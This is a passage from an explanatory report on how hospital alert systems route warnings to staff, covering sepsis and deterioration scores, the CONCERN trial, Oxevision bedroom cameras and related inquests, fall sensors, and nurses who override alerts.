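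But the remote nurse's mistakes are hard to find. When the nurse dismisses an alert, ward staff have no sign that the software flagged the patient, and the nurse has seen only the chart. A hospital that sends alerts to a remote nurse first should therefore audit a sample of the dismissed ones to see what happened to those patients. It should also record how long each review takes, because the review delays help for patients who need it.

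Kaiser's evaluation, published in 2020, has a stronger design than the before-and-after study at RWJBarnabas. The hospitals started using the system at different times, so the researchers could compare patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals using it with patients who would have triggered an alert at hospitals that did not have it yet. After adjustment, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the alerts led to a response. A change that affected every hospital at once, such as a mild flu season, is less likely to explain that result. But the researchers compared the whole programme with no programme, so the result doesn't show how much the remote nurses contributed.

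The programme later covered all 21 hospitals. *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management*, a 2025 review, lists a study of the programme with 11,723 cases and controls. It describes a model that uses 99 variables and is supported by a team of virtual nurses. Neither that review nor the 2020 evaluation shows how well the programme performs today. Patients, treatments and charting habits have changed since Kaiser chose its threshold, so the old results are better evidence about the design than about the current service.

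### The nurse at the bedside

UC San Diego's COMPOSER system predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage the organs within hours. Its alert appears in the electronic record for the patient's nurse, who decides whether to call a physician. Unlike a remote nurse, this nurse can check at once whether the patient looks ill, but is also caring for other patients. A nurse who thinks the alert is right still has to reach a physician who agrees.

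*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,217 adults with sepsis at two emergency departments between January 2021 and April 2023. It compares the 705 days before the model's alerts began with the 145 days afterwards. In-hospital deaths among patients with sepsis were 1.9 percentage points lower than expected, a relative fall of 17%. The rate at which staff completed the recommended set of sepsis tests and treatments was 5 percentage points higher.

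If patients arrived at a steady rate, about 1,060 of the 6,217 came after the alerts began, so a fall of 1.9 percentage points means about 20 fewer deaths. The researchers used earlier trends to estimate what would have happened without the alerts, adjusting for differences between patients. This is better than comparing two averages, but the earlier period includes much of the Covid-19 pandemic and the later one is less than five months long. The improvement in treatment also suggests that the alerts helped, since one would expect it if nurses were calling physicians sooner.

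UC San Diego researchers built COMPOSER, so the hospital did not have to accept an outside supplier's threshold. The time limits come from sepsis care, where staff are supposed to give antibiotics and fluids within a few hours. Members of the hospital's quality department co-wrote the study, which suggests that someone responsible for patient safety was following the results, though not necessarily each alert.

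COMPOSER also reduces false alarms in an unusual way. It labels a case "indeterminate" when the patient's data are unlike those it was trained on, for example because values are missing or wrong (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). But results may be missing because the patient arrived ten minutes ago in a very bad state. The Dutch version of the cataract agent Dora instead treats incomplete information as a possible concern. A hospital using COMPOSER could get some of the same protection by asking staff to complete the measurements of every indeterminate patient.

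Later research has used COMPOSER's score without testing whether the alert saves lives. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, a multicentre study, used the score to sort patients into "possible" and "probable" sepsis when a clinician suspected the condition. The evidence for the alert therefore still comes mainly from the before-and-after study.

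At Stanford, the Epic index alerts the patient's nurse and physician at the same time, so the nurse doesn't have to persuade the physician to look. When the score reaches 65, both are told to meet briefly and work through a checklist. Stanford tested the score on 6,232 of its own patients before choosing 65. The Stanford study reports that precision and recall at that threshold were both 20%, so about one alert in five was followed by a deterioration in the next 6 to 18 hours, and the alerts caught about one deterioration in five. Pennic describes a score above 60 as having a high positive predictive value, which doesn't fit well with 20% precision, although a longer time window would produce a better figure.

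The Stanford researchers then compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. A patient scoring 65.2 should be almost identical to one scoring 64.8, except that only the first triggers an alert. According to the study's abstract, patients' measured characteristics did not jump at the threshold. Scoring above the threshold was associated with a 10.4-point reduction in the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The result applies only to patients near 65, since someone scoring 90 has no near-identical counterpart who went without an alert.

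Stanford counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome that its alerts should prevent, while RWJBarnabas wanted its alerts to produce more of these calls. Both choices are reasonable, because a ward team that deals with a problem early may not need the rapid response team, but an alert sent to the rapid response team is meant to bring it to the bedside. Comparing the two programmes by their rapid response calls would therefore make one look like a failure even if both worked as intended.

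Sarah Rossetti, a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia University, illustrates the risk of leaving out the bedside nurse with a hypothetical case in *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026). A patient is due for insulin, but their meal hasn't arrived, so the nurse holds back the insulin and gives them crackers. Software meant to shorten hospital stays finds no insulin in the record and recommends it to a junior doctor, who gives it. The patient's blood sugar then drops to a critical level. The nurse was right to hold back the dose and was the person who knew why it was missing. A deterioration alert is less dangerous because it prompts a visit rather than a drug, but the rapid response team should still speak to the nurse before changing the treatment.

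### CONCERN: a score that interrupts nobody

Rossetti's system, CONCERN, is based on what nurses do when they are worried. A nurse who thinks a patient looks wrong may check him more often, record vital signs at unusual hours or add a comment, before any measurement is clearly abnormal. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that colleagues rarely look at these notes, even though a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene without waiting for physical signs. CONCERN uses machine learning to detect these charting patterns and shows the whole care team whether the patient's risk is low, medium or high. Rossetti reports that it can identify risk up to two days earlier than other scores.

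The researchers chose the levels and designed the display with nurses and prescribing clinicians. Nobody has to acknowledge a change from low to medium or respond to it by a deadline. A nurse may feel more confident calling a physician who can see the same warning.

*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025), published in Nature Medicine, reports the trial, which ran from October 2020 to October 2022 at four hospitals in two health systems. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, including ordinary wards and intensive care units, to use CONCERN or continue with usual care, with 37 units in each group. Assigning whole units made sense because a nurse who uses the display for one patient can't easily ignore it for the next. The trial included adults who had been in hospital for more than 24 hours and on a study unit for more than 12. It excluded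 patients in hospice or palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate or do-not-intubate orders.

| | CONCERN | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 37 | 37 |
| Patients | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| In-hospital deaths | 0.55% | 0.95% |
| Approximate number of deaths | 182 | 265 |

NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for clinicians, calculates from these death rates that one fewer patient died for every 250 on the CONCERN units. The raw rates differ by 42%, but the adjusted risk of death was 35.6% lower, so the usual-care patients may have been somewhat sicker at the start. Patients on the CONCERN units also went home more than half a day earlier on average, and their risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

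Their risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was about 25% higher. Rossetti presents this as timely transfer, which is plausible because fewer patients died. However, the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed unplanned transfers among the bad outcomes the system should reduce. It also listed cardiac arrests and readmissions within 30 days, which Rossetti's summary leaves out.

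This is the best evidence for any of the four routes because units were randomly assigned to get the system. The effect is surprisingly large, though, for a display that staff can ignore. Physicians who worked on both kinds of unit may have become more watchful everywhere, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one. But with only 37 units in each group, a few units with very sick patients could noticeably change the result. Rossetti is named as an inventor on a patent application for CONCERN, so a replication by researchers with no stake in it would be valuable.

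Rossetti also reports that, of 100 patients on the CONCERN units who had an unplanned transfer to intensive care before confirmed sepsis, 54 had a rise in their CONCERN score during the previous 48 hours. Those among the 54 who died had all waited at least 36 hours for transfer after the rise, and each hour of delay was associated with 28% higher odds of death. That figure can't be a general rule, because over 12 hours it would multiply the odds of death by 19. The analysis included only 54 patients and didn't assign them to early or late transfer, so it generally supports acting early but doesn't provide a reliable deadline.

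Clinicians checked CONCERN against the records of 37 patients and agreed with it in 36 cases (97%). The one disagreement was among five patients whom the reviewers had picked at random from the 128 whose scores stayed low throughout. Missed escalations would occur in this low-score group, and the clinicians agreed with CONCERN in only four of the five cases they checked there. Five records are far too few to estimate a rate, but the disagreement suggests that a larger audit should focus on patients whose scores stay low.

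Since CONCERN depends on nurses' behaviour, it can also fail when that behaviour changes. A nurse with too many patients may be worried about one of them and have no time to chart. Rossetti reports that nurses wrote fewer comments about patients whose main language wasn't English, so the system may have less data on those patients. If a hospital introduces sensors that enter vital signs automatically, frequent measurements will no longer show that a nurse is worried, and the developers will have to retrain the model.

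A passive display also makes later review harder. A patient's score may turn red without anyone opening the screen, and the event log will contain no message or acknowledgement. To find out whether staff saw the score, a hospital would have to combine the score history with records of who viewed the chart and when.

### How much the route explains

The reported effects on deaths look comparable at first, but each one describes a different group of patients.

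| Programme | First recipient | Patients counted | Compared with | Reported effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | High-risk patients | Earlier patients | 4.5 points lower; adjusted odds 18% lower |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurse | Ward patients who reached the threshold | Hospitals without the system yet | Adjusted risk 16% lower |
| COMPOSER | Bedside nurse | Emergency patients with sepsis | Earlier patients | 1.9 points lower; 17% relative fall |
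| CONCERN | Nobody; display only | Most adults on the study units | Units randomly assigned to usual care | 0.4 points lower; adjusted risk 36% lower |

CONCERN has the largest relative effect but the smallest absolute one because few patients in its trial died. A hospital could use the table to argue for either the passive display or the rapid response team, depending on whether it compared relative or absolute effects. The scores, thresholds and staff training also differed, and any of these could matter more than who received the alert.

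The CONCERN trial supports the claim that displaying this score saved lives compared with not displaying it. It doesn't show that a silent display is better than an alert, because no unit received CONCERN as an alert. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a New York study with a similar limit. For some of the 2,740 patients, the software sent alerts to ward staff or a rapid response team. For the others, it created alerts but did not send them. Patients whose alerts were sent were more likely to have their care escalated and less likely to die. The patients with unsent alerts are a good comparison group because they were similarly ill, but the comparison shows only the value of sending alerts, not who should receive them.

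Stronger designs are possible without randomisation. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of such methods, includes a Canadian study of a system called CHARTwatch. Its researchers compared the change over time in 13,649 general-medicine admissions with the change in 8,470 admissions to other units that had no alerts. The same method could be used to study routing by comparing wards that change who receives alerts with wards that don't.

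RWJBarnabas, St. Luke's and Stanford all use the Epic index but send its alerts to different people, which makes it a natural starting point for studying who should receive them. Comparing the three would mostly measure other differences between the hospitals. A single large system could instead randomly assign its wards to send alerts to the rapid response team, a remote nurse or the bedside nurse, using the same threshold and suppression rules on every ward.

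Such a trial would need about 5,700 high-risk patients for each route to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between death rates of 18.6% and 16.6%, and more because patients on the same ward tend to be similar. RWJBarnabas's evaluation included 23,132, so a health system of that size could run the trial over several years. The trial could detect differences in the time from alert to bedside much sooner, if staff recorded when they arrived as well as when they tapped "acknowledge".

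## Cameras in patients' rooms: activity logs and unanswered alerts

Studies of deterioration scores seldom report how long a patient waited between an alert and a visit. Coroners have examined this wait on English mental health wards, many of which use Oxevision, a bedroom camera system that alerts staff when, for example, a patient stays in the bathroom for more than three minutes. In at least two inquests, coroners heard that somebody had silenced or reset an alert and nobody had checked on the patient in time.

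### What the camera measures and when it alerts staff

The infrared camera tracks a patient's breathing and pulse. It detects the pulse from "micro-blushes", changes in the skin that the naked eye can't see, according to BBC News' *Mental health inquiry evidence prompts 'refocus'*. NSUN, a network run by users of mental health services, notes that the camera's maker, Oxehealth, rebranded as LIO in August 2025. LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients to be examined* reports that half of England's mental health trusts, the NHS organisations that run the wards, have used the system. Channel 4 News' *The mental health patients being monitored by controversial camera system* puts current use at 40%.

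Staff see the results on a screen with a tile for each room. Channel 4 News' *Why cameras in mental health bedrooms are under scrutiny* describes a demonstration in which the tiles turned green, yellow or red depending on the alert. To check a patient's pulse and breathing rate, a member of staff selects the room, and a video appears for 15 seconds while the software measures them.

The law firm Ison Harrison's *A long wait for answers* describes evidence at the inquest of Nicholas Markham that a camera system able to measure breathing was not designed to raise an alarm if the breathing stopped. Staff therefore had no alert to answer, although a nurse could easily assume that such a system would send one. They rarely recorded his vital signs during the night and repeatedly noted "movement". Their last entry described him as "asleep" when he had already died. The coroner found that some staff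 had misunderstood the system and taken undue reassurance from it.

The camera can't see into the bathroom, so the system can report only how long a patient there has been out of view. Larsen-Wright and Adams report in *Essex mental health patient died despite staff alarm* that an alarm sounds on the staff's tablets after three minutes. Staff must then check on the patient in person, but they can clear the alert on the screen without going to the room.

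The video and vital signs therefore form an activity log, and the times of alerts and resets form an event log.

### The afternoon of 6 July 2022

Morgan-Rose Hart was 18 and had moved three weeks earlier to Chelmer ward, an adult mental health ward in Harlow, Essex. After her inquest, the coroner, Hayes (2023), in *Morgan-Rose Hart*, issued a prevention of future deaths report, which coroners must write when an inquest reveals a continuing risk to others. It supports the following timeline:

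| Time | What the coroner records |
|---|---|
| Morning | Hart tries to get unescorted leave, though her clinician has authorised only escorted leave. Nobody tells the nurse in charge. |
| 14:06 | Staff physically check on her for the last time. |
| After 14:06 | Staff miss the next hourly observation and falsify later entries. |
| 15:31 | An unidentified person resets her bathroom alert on display 01. |
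| Time not given | Staff try several times to take her vital signs through Oxevision, but an amber tile shows that she is in the bathroom. |
| 16:20:37 | Staff find her unresponsive on the bathroom floor and begin resuscitation. |
| 16:27 | Paramedics arrive. |
| 12 July | Hart dies in hospital. |

Hart was alone for about 50 minutes after the reset, and nobody had physically checked on her for 2 hours and 14 minutes. The jury concluded that she died by misadventure to which neglect contributed. It listed the improper muting or resetting of alerts among the failures that left her unattended.

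The coroner's report doesn't give the time Hart entered the bathroom. If the system worked as witnesses described, she was there by about 15:28. Larsen-Wright and Adams report that the warning was "active" for more than 52 minutes. They may have counted from the start of the alert, but the coroner's report describes a reset. The report doesn't explain why the person reset the alert, or establish that a visit at 15:31 would have saved her.

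The failed attempts to take Hart's pulse are almost as troubling as the reset, because each one showed a member of staff that she was still out of the camera's view, and nobody knocked on the door. Doughty Street Chambers' *Morgan-Rose Hart*, an account by her mother's barristers, adds that staff carried out most observations through Oxevision, against the trust's policy, and that most staff had no training in it.

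Another patient of the same trust, 16-year-old Elise Sebastian, had died 15 months earlier. She was supposed to have one-to-one care. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of a BBC report, the alert system for her bedroom was muted and she was alone for 28 minutes. A thorough investigation of the muted alert would have given the trust good reason to check how staff on its other wards cleared alerts.

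Henok Gebrsslasie died in August 2021 on a ward in Coventry that was trying out Oxevision. BBC News' *Mental health patient not checked for three hours* reports that staff should have checked on him every 15 minutes, so they missed about 12 checks. Oxevision captured the events surrounding his death, but the recording could have helped on the day only if someone had been watching. It could help the jury in 2025, which found that multiple failures in his supervision and care contributed to his death, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Henok Gebrsslasie* (2025).

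Staff can ignore an alarm even when no camera is involved. Reid (2026) records in *Lucy Phelan* that alarms from a bedside monitor in a Redditch emergency department went unheeded for about nine minutes after a patient collapsed. Her readings also appeared on a screen at the main nursing station. When everybody can see an alert, each person may think somebody else will respond.

### How the trust responded

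In its reply to the coroner, the trust said the bathroom alert now returns every three minutes until the patient comes out, even if staff keep resetting it (Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust, 2024). The trust also said it had replaced the word "mute" with "reset" and begun retraining its clinical staff.

Under the new setting, Hart's alert would have returned 16 times between 15:31 and the moment staff found her, giving them 16 more chances to check on her. That is a real improvement, but staff could have cleared all 16 from the same screen, and the reply doesn't describe any step that sends a repeated alert to someone else. The surgical wards with wearable sensors, described earlier, sent an alert to the senior nurse if nobody had acknowledged it after 30 minutes. That rule would not have helped Hart either, since a reset looks like an acknowledgement. The alert needs to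 reach a second person when nobody has visited the patient, even if someone has cleared it on the screen.

Repeating the alert also adds to alert fatigue. If 20 patients on a ward each take one 14-minute shower a day, staff receive 80 alerts instead of 20, nearly all for patients who are washing. After so many false alarms, a nurse may well reset an alert without checking on the patient. The hospital could set a longer interval for patients at low risk, but Hart might have been in that group, because her observation level had fallen from constant to hourly during her three weeks on the ward.

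The trust supervises this through spot checks and DATIX, its incident-reporting system. It wrote that DATIX data showed staff "responding to alerts which has resulted in no harm". This is weak evidence, because staff file incident reports when they notice that something has gone wrong. If a nurse resets an alert without checking the patient, the patient will usually be found safe later, and nobody will have a reason to file a report.

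Spot checks can also miss staff who reset alerts without visiting the patient. If staff do this for 5% of alerts, a manager who watches them handle 10 alerts has a 60% chance of seeing no lapse. The chance is probably higher in practice, because staff are unlikely to behave the same way when watched.

### Finding an unanswered alert in the log

An event log records every alert, day and night. To find the unanswered ones, a hospital has to match each alert with evidence of a visit.

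Corridor cameras or a card reader beside the bedroom door could provide evidence of a visit. If nurses had to tap a card at the door to clear an alert, they would at least have to walk there. The software could then page the nurse in charge whenever nobody reached the room within five minutes of an alert. In Hart's case, that page would have gone out by 15:36, almost 45 minutes before staff found her. If the nurse in charge had been responsible for the failure or was on a break, the page would have needed to go to another manager.

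The log should also show who cleared the alert. Hayes records that staff borrowed one another's security passes and that a visitor's pass issued that day gave access to the nursing office. The trust has since begun giving temporary staff numbered passes and recording who has each one. From these records, an investigator can see who could have entered the office, but not who touched the screen if several people were inside. A personal login for resets would identify that person directly, but the trust's reply doesn't mention one.

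On Chelmer ward, the trust already had the records that could have exposed the falsified observations. The observation sheets suggested that someone had checked on Hart, but CCTV showed that several entries made after 14:06 could not be correct. Senior nurses had signed off observation sheets that recorded no therapeutic engagement. The trust did not review that afternoon's footage until about two weeks after Hart's death, when a matron received a report that staff had not observed her properly. If staff had also falsified sheets on earlier days, a person assigned to compare a few hours of footage with the sheets each week might have discovered it sooner.

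Some trusts do receive summaries. The Lampard Inquiry, the public inquiry into the Essex deaths, lists the company's weekly and monthly usage reports and reports on "stopped rooms" among the evidence from two other trusts. A weekly report can reach a manager up to seven days after an unanswered alert, too late to help the patient concerned. It could still protect later patients if it counted how often staff reset an alert without visiting the patient, and if a named manager had to explain those resets.

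The Essex trust has introduced tablets for recording observations, and ward managers can audit the entries every day. It also requires staff to preserve Oxevision and CCTV footage after an incident. The daily audit is more useful for preventing harm, but tablet entries, like paper ones, can be false, so managers have to check them against footage or door records.

### Do the cameras make patients safer?

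Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety, counted 1,774 incidents in which the system helped staff respond to patients who could otherwise have come to serious harm, according to LBC. She has also credited it with preventing falls on a dementia ward and reducing staff paperwork. The count comes from the company and doesn't show how many patients would have come to harm without the camera, because staff might have found some of them on ordinary rounds.

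The figure is also hard to judge without knowing how many serious alerts staff left unanswered. If they responded properly to 1,774 and missed 10, the record would be good but not perfect, but if they missed 500, trusts would urgently need to change how they respond. The company or the trusts could calculate the number of unanswered alerts from the event logs if they also know when staff reached the room.

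The research on Oxevision is disputed. Stop Oxevision, the campaign group that published *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), also publishes a critique whose title claims that a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of other studies) found no statistically significant link between Oxevision and four of five measures of patient safety. Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?* reports concerns about conflicts of interest in the research supporting Oxevision. The Lampard Inquiry asked two biostatisticians and a consultant mental health nurse for expert evidence.

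A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the cameras have no effect, especially on rare events such as deaths. Cozens similarly argued in October 2026 that the evidence should not be read as proof that Oxevision is ineffective or unsafe. She may be right, but a trust needs some evidence of benefit before it puts a camera in a bedroom, and a lack of proof of harm isn't evidence of benefit.

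Trusts could get such evidence from a trial like CONCERN, by randomly assigning wards to use the cameras or not and comparing injuries from falls and self-harm. Deaths would be too rare to compare. On the camera wards, researchers should also measure the time from each alert to a visit. If most visits come late, a disappointing result might be due to staffing rather than the cameras.

### Consent and checks in person

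One NHS worker, whom Channel 4 News calls Loretta, had raised concerns about the system before she became a patient herself. She says the hospital used it in her care after she had refused. She moved her mattress into the bathroom to get away from the camera and slept there, although the shower came on every couple of hours. She was harder to protect there because the camera couldn't see her.

A campaigner told the inquiry that the Essex trust had for years relied on posters with "vague" wording for consent, according to BBC News' *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system*. A 2025 assurance review gave only "limited assurance" about how the trust obtained consent. In March 2026, the trust had to compensate a patient after she complained to the health service ombudsman. According to Stop Oxevision, the trust then considered pausing the system, but kept it and introduced an opt-in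 policy, under which the system stays off unless the patient gives informed consent. Britain's data-protection regulator has since opened an investigation.

The opt-in policy can also show whether the cameras have replaced staff. If 6 of a ward's 20 patients opt out and the ward can't keep them safe without extra nurses, it has been relying on the cameras to do part of the nurses' work, not just to add to ordinary care.

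Cozens told Channel 4 News that Oxevision "was never designed to replace nurses", but Hayes was concerned that some staff had used it instead of face-to-face observations. Even a camera system that detects a pulse perfectly is a poor substitute, because much of what nurses need to know isn't visible. On the day of her collapse, Hart received flowers meant for somebody else and tried to call relatives to find out who had sent them. According to the coroner's report, the day's events triggered an emotional response, and nobody talked to her to see if she was all right.

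The company doesn't accept responsibility for how wards use its product. When asked whether LIO checked that hospitals followed its preferred consent model, Cozens said that it was the manufacturer and did not tell organisations how to use the technology. Trusts therefore have to decide much of this themselves. The Lampard Inquiry's list of documents includes a letter from NHS England on camera monitoring in mental health wards, but trusts also write their own operating procedures. The inquiry's *Hearing Day 55 Evidence* (2026) includes both the tenth and twelfth versions of the Essex trust's procedure. A temporary nurse who learned an earlier version could easily get the current one wrong.

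In-person observation can also fail. At Tolworth Hospital in London, Lajos Mandrik was supposed to be checked four times an hour on 13 September 2023, but nobody was assigned to do it. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Lajos Mandrik* (2026) attributes this to "human error within an inadequate system". To keep a ward safe, a trust that removes its cameras would still have to assign each check to a named person and find out whether it happened.

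The Lampard Inquiry (2026), which is investigating deaths under Essex mental health services between 2000 and 2023, changed the focus of its July hearing to include the continued use of Oxevision cameras. On October 20, lawyers for bereaved families asked it to recommend suspending the cameras in psychiatric wards across England, as EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026) reports. They said that five patients at the Essex trust had died by suicide or unexpectedly within two years while the system was monitoring them, according to UA.News' *Families call for ban on cameras in England's psychiatric wards*. The inquiry's chair, Kate Lampard, was then considering whether to issue interim recommendations. The five deaths justify examining every alert in those cases, but we can't tell whether the cameras raised or lowered the death rate without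 knowing how many patients were monitored and their level of risk.

### Fall alerts at Emory

A fall alert is easier to judge than a bathroom alert because staff usually learn whether the patient fell. Emory Healthcare, a hospital system in Georgia, uses a VirtuSense sensor that measures distances with laser light (lidar) instead of filming the room. Health Tech World's *VirtuSense* describes a unit opposite the bed that scans 30 times a second. The software checks for movements patients tend to make before getting up.

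Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026) reports that Emory tested VirtuSense's system on one unit, recorded fewer falls and fewer falls with injury, and then extended it to five more hospitals. The company's founder, Deepak Gaddipati, estimates that the system can detect signs 30 to 60 seconds before some patients rise. It tells the patient that help is on the way as it alerts staff.

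Health Data Management gives no fall rates for the pilot and says the project's design can't separate the sensor's effect from that of the new working routine. Emory was also introducing remote nurses. Emory Healthcare's (2025) announcement of the technology at its Midtown hospital said they would help with admissions, medication and discharge, which could have given bedside nurses more time to answer alerts.

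Falls on a single unit can also drop by chance. A hypothetical 30-bed unit with 3 falls per 1,000 patient-days would average about 16 falls in six months, but it would have 10 or fewer about 7% of the time with no change in care. A hospital that chooses its worst unit for a pilot is even more likely to see an improvement, because an unusually bad period is usually followed by a more ordinary one. VirtuSense's own claim of an average 74% reduction in falls with injury needs the same caution.

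Advisory Board (2017) describes an older pilot in which alerts went first to a monitoring technician, who spoke to the patient through a two-way audio link and called a nurse if that didn't work. None of the 98 monitored patients had an unassisted fall in three months, compared with 4.06 falls per 1,000 patient-days among patients with standard precautions. The pilot was too small for this to be strong evidence that the system prevented falls. If the 98 patients stayed five days each, the standard rate would have produced only about two falls on average, with a 14% chance of none.

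The technician is still useful because a voice in the room can reach the patient at once, while a nurse who needs 90 seconds to notice an alert and cross the ward will arrive too late if the warning is only 30 to 60 seconds. The voice works less well for patients who are confused or hard of hearing, who are often the most likely to fall. A hospital should therefore record the time from alert to arrival as well as the number of falls. If most nurses arrive after the patient is standing, any improvement in the fall rate probably came from something else.

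### When a person reviews the video first

Care homes for people with dementia have used video both to detect falls and to learn from them. *Realtime video detection of falls in dementia care facility* links video detection to reduced emergency care. It cites a 2017 pilot by Bayen, Jacquemot and colleagues that reported fewer falls when people reviewed video of them. *Automated Fall Detection With Quality Improvement "Rewind" to Reduce Falls* (Rantz, Banerjee and Cattoor, 2014) describes a similar approach in hospitals, which used Kinect motion sensors instead of ordinary video and let staff "rewind" the data to see what had led to a fall.

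A supplier can also have its own employees check each clip before anyone at the care home gets an alert. Suppose the software flags 10 clips a night and one shows a real fall. With a reviewer, care staff receive one call instead of ten. But if the reviewer wrongly dismisses one in 20 real falls, the system doesn't alert staff to those falls, and the mistakes are as hard to find as a remote nurse's.

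Whether the reviewer or care staff get the alert first matters less when a resident is already on the floor, because a one-minute delay is short compared with lying there until the morning round. For a predicted fall, the same minute would use up all of VirtuSense's warning time. Alternatively, the system could alert care staff immediately and let the reviewer cancel the call while staff are on their way. A slow reviewer would then not delay help, though a mistaken cancellation would still turn staff back.

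The care home should know who these reviewers are and what they can view. A reviewer who sees only the flagged clip intrudes less than one who can watch the room at any time. The event log should record each viewing as well as each alert, so the home can find out if someone watched a resident without a reason. A lidar scan of a resident undressing reveals less than video would, but lidar may also make it harder to see why a resident fell.

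How long the supplier keeps the footage affects privacy and safety. If it keeps only the flagged clips, it deletes the evidence of every fall the software missed. A carer who finds a bruise on Wednesday can't check Monday night's video if the system erased it after 24 hours. Keeping everything for a week would allow that check but would also store six more days of footage of a resident's private life. A compromise is to keep the full recording briefly and save the relevant part whenever staff find someone on the floor or discover an unexplained injury.

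Those saved recordings are also useful for retraining, because reviewers label only the clips the system flagged, so their labels leave out the falls it missed. Labels on Hippocratic AI's escalated calls have the same gap. Reviewers can also wrongly label a clip "no fall" when a resident slid slowly to the floor behind the bed. A supplier that trains on these labels should have a second person check a random sample of the dismissed clips, and should tell the care home and its residents that their footage is being used to train the next version.

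## Nurses who disagree with an alert

The person who reset the bathroom alert on the Essex ward apparently never checked on the patient, leaving them without help. A nurse can also decline an alert after examining the patient because she has noticed something the software can't detect, and her decision may protect the patient. An event log may show both cases as an alert that nobody followed.

### A sepsis flag in Nevada

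Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a sepsis alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. As he listened to the ambulance report, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to take the woman to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

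When Hart examined her, he found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys weren't working well. He warned that a routine amount of fluid could be too much for her body and end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them stepped in and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

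The flag may have been correct. Low blood pressure is a common sign of sepsis, and the article doesn't report whether the woman had sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol required after the flag, and he could have done so while agreeing that she might have sepsis. If the software had offered him only "accept" and "dismiss", neither would have recorded his reason. A developer who later found "dismiss" in the log could have counted a correct alert as a false alarm and retrained the model on it, when the hospital needed to change the protocol instead. Requiring staff to ask about dialysis before giving fluids might have been enough.

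Hart could refuse to give the fluids, but he couldn't prescribe dopamine. If no physician had been within earshot, the woman would have gone untreated until he found one. The charge nurse had reason to hurry, since early treatment matters in sepsis and wrongly withholding fluids can do serious harm. The published account seems to be mainly Hart's. The hospital wouldn't discuss the case, but a spokesperson described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff. But under the protocol, the flag was already an instruction before Hart examined the patient.

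### The BioButton at UC Davis

UC Davis Health in California introduced a wearable sensor called the BioButton on its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023 and described it as "transformational". Patients wore it on the chest, where it continuously tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, who has been a nurse at UC Davis for 17 years, told Scientific American that the alerts flagged a change in vital signs without specifics, and that she often found nothing wrong when she followed them up.

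Beebe also represented the California Nurses Association, whose contract allowed her to request a formal discussion with managers before the devices arrived. The nurses wanted to know how the sensor would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to an alert. Beebe says managers had few clear answers. A response deadline would also have mattered for the event log, because without one nobody can say when an alert that a nurse has put off counts as unanswered.

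Patients on this unit are at particular risk of hemorrhagic strokes (bleeding in the brain), and nurses heard that the BioButton could help detect them early. Beebe objects that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing are late signs of such a stroke. A nurse is more likely to notice first that the patient is hard to wake, slurs words or has trouble balancing, none of which the BioButton measured.

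The pilot ended after about a year. According to Beebe, the hospital found that nurses noticed problems in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis Health said it had tested the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and decided against it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. These accounts mostly agree, and the sensor may still have measured accurately. Nurses on a transplant unit watch very sick patients closely, so a device has little chance to detect a problem first. On a ward where staff take vital signs every four hours, the same sensor might give useful warning.

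Neither account includes figures. The hospital could have compared the time of each alert with the time a nurse first recorded a concern about the same patient. Scientific American did not include a response from the device's maker, who might have explained why the alerts gave so little detail.

### Accepting a wrong alert and dismissing a correct one

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a wrong output because software produced it, even when other evidence contradicts it. The charge nurse's insistence on fluids may be an example. People can also rely too much on the absence of an alert, as staff did on Nicholas Markham's ward, where the camera system had no alarm for a patient who stopped breathing. The opposite error is to dismiss a correct output, which nurses can easily do on a ward where most alerts are false.

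In Google's test of AMIE, independent physicians judged at least 46% of the reviewing physicians' approvals inappropriate. When the reviewing physicians edited AMIE's diagnosis, they made it worse more often than better.

But the reviewers didn't know who had done each interview, and they were just as ready to send the messages that followed interviews by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The experiment suggests that people approve a finished draft too readily, whoever wrote it. It doesn't show that they trust software more than colleagues, and it didn't test nurses or bedside alerts.

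The reviewers saw only the transcript and the note, so they had no information about the patient that AMIE lacked, whereas Hart had seen the catheter. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how patients walk or answer questions. An override is probably more valuable when it rests on something missing from the record than when the nurse and the software have the same data.

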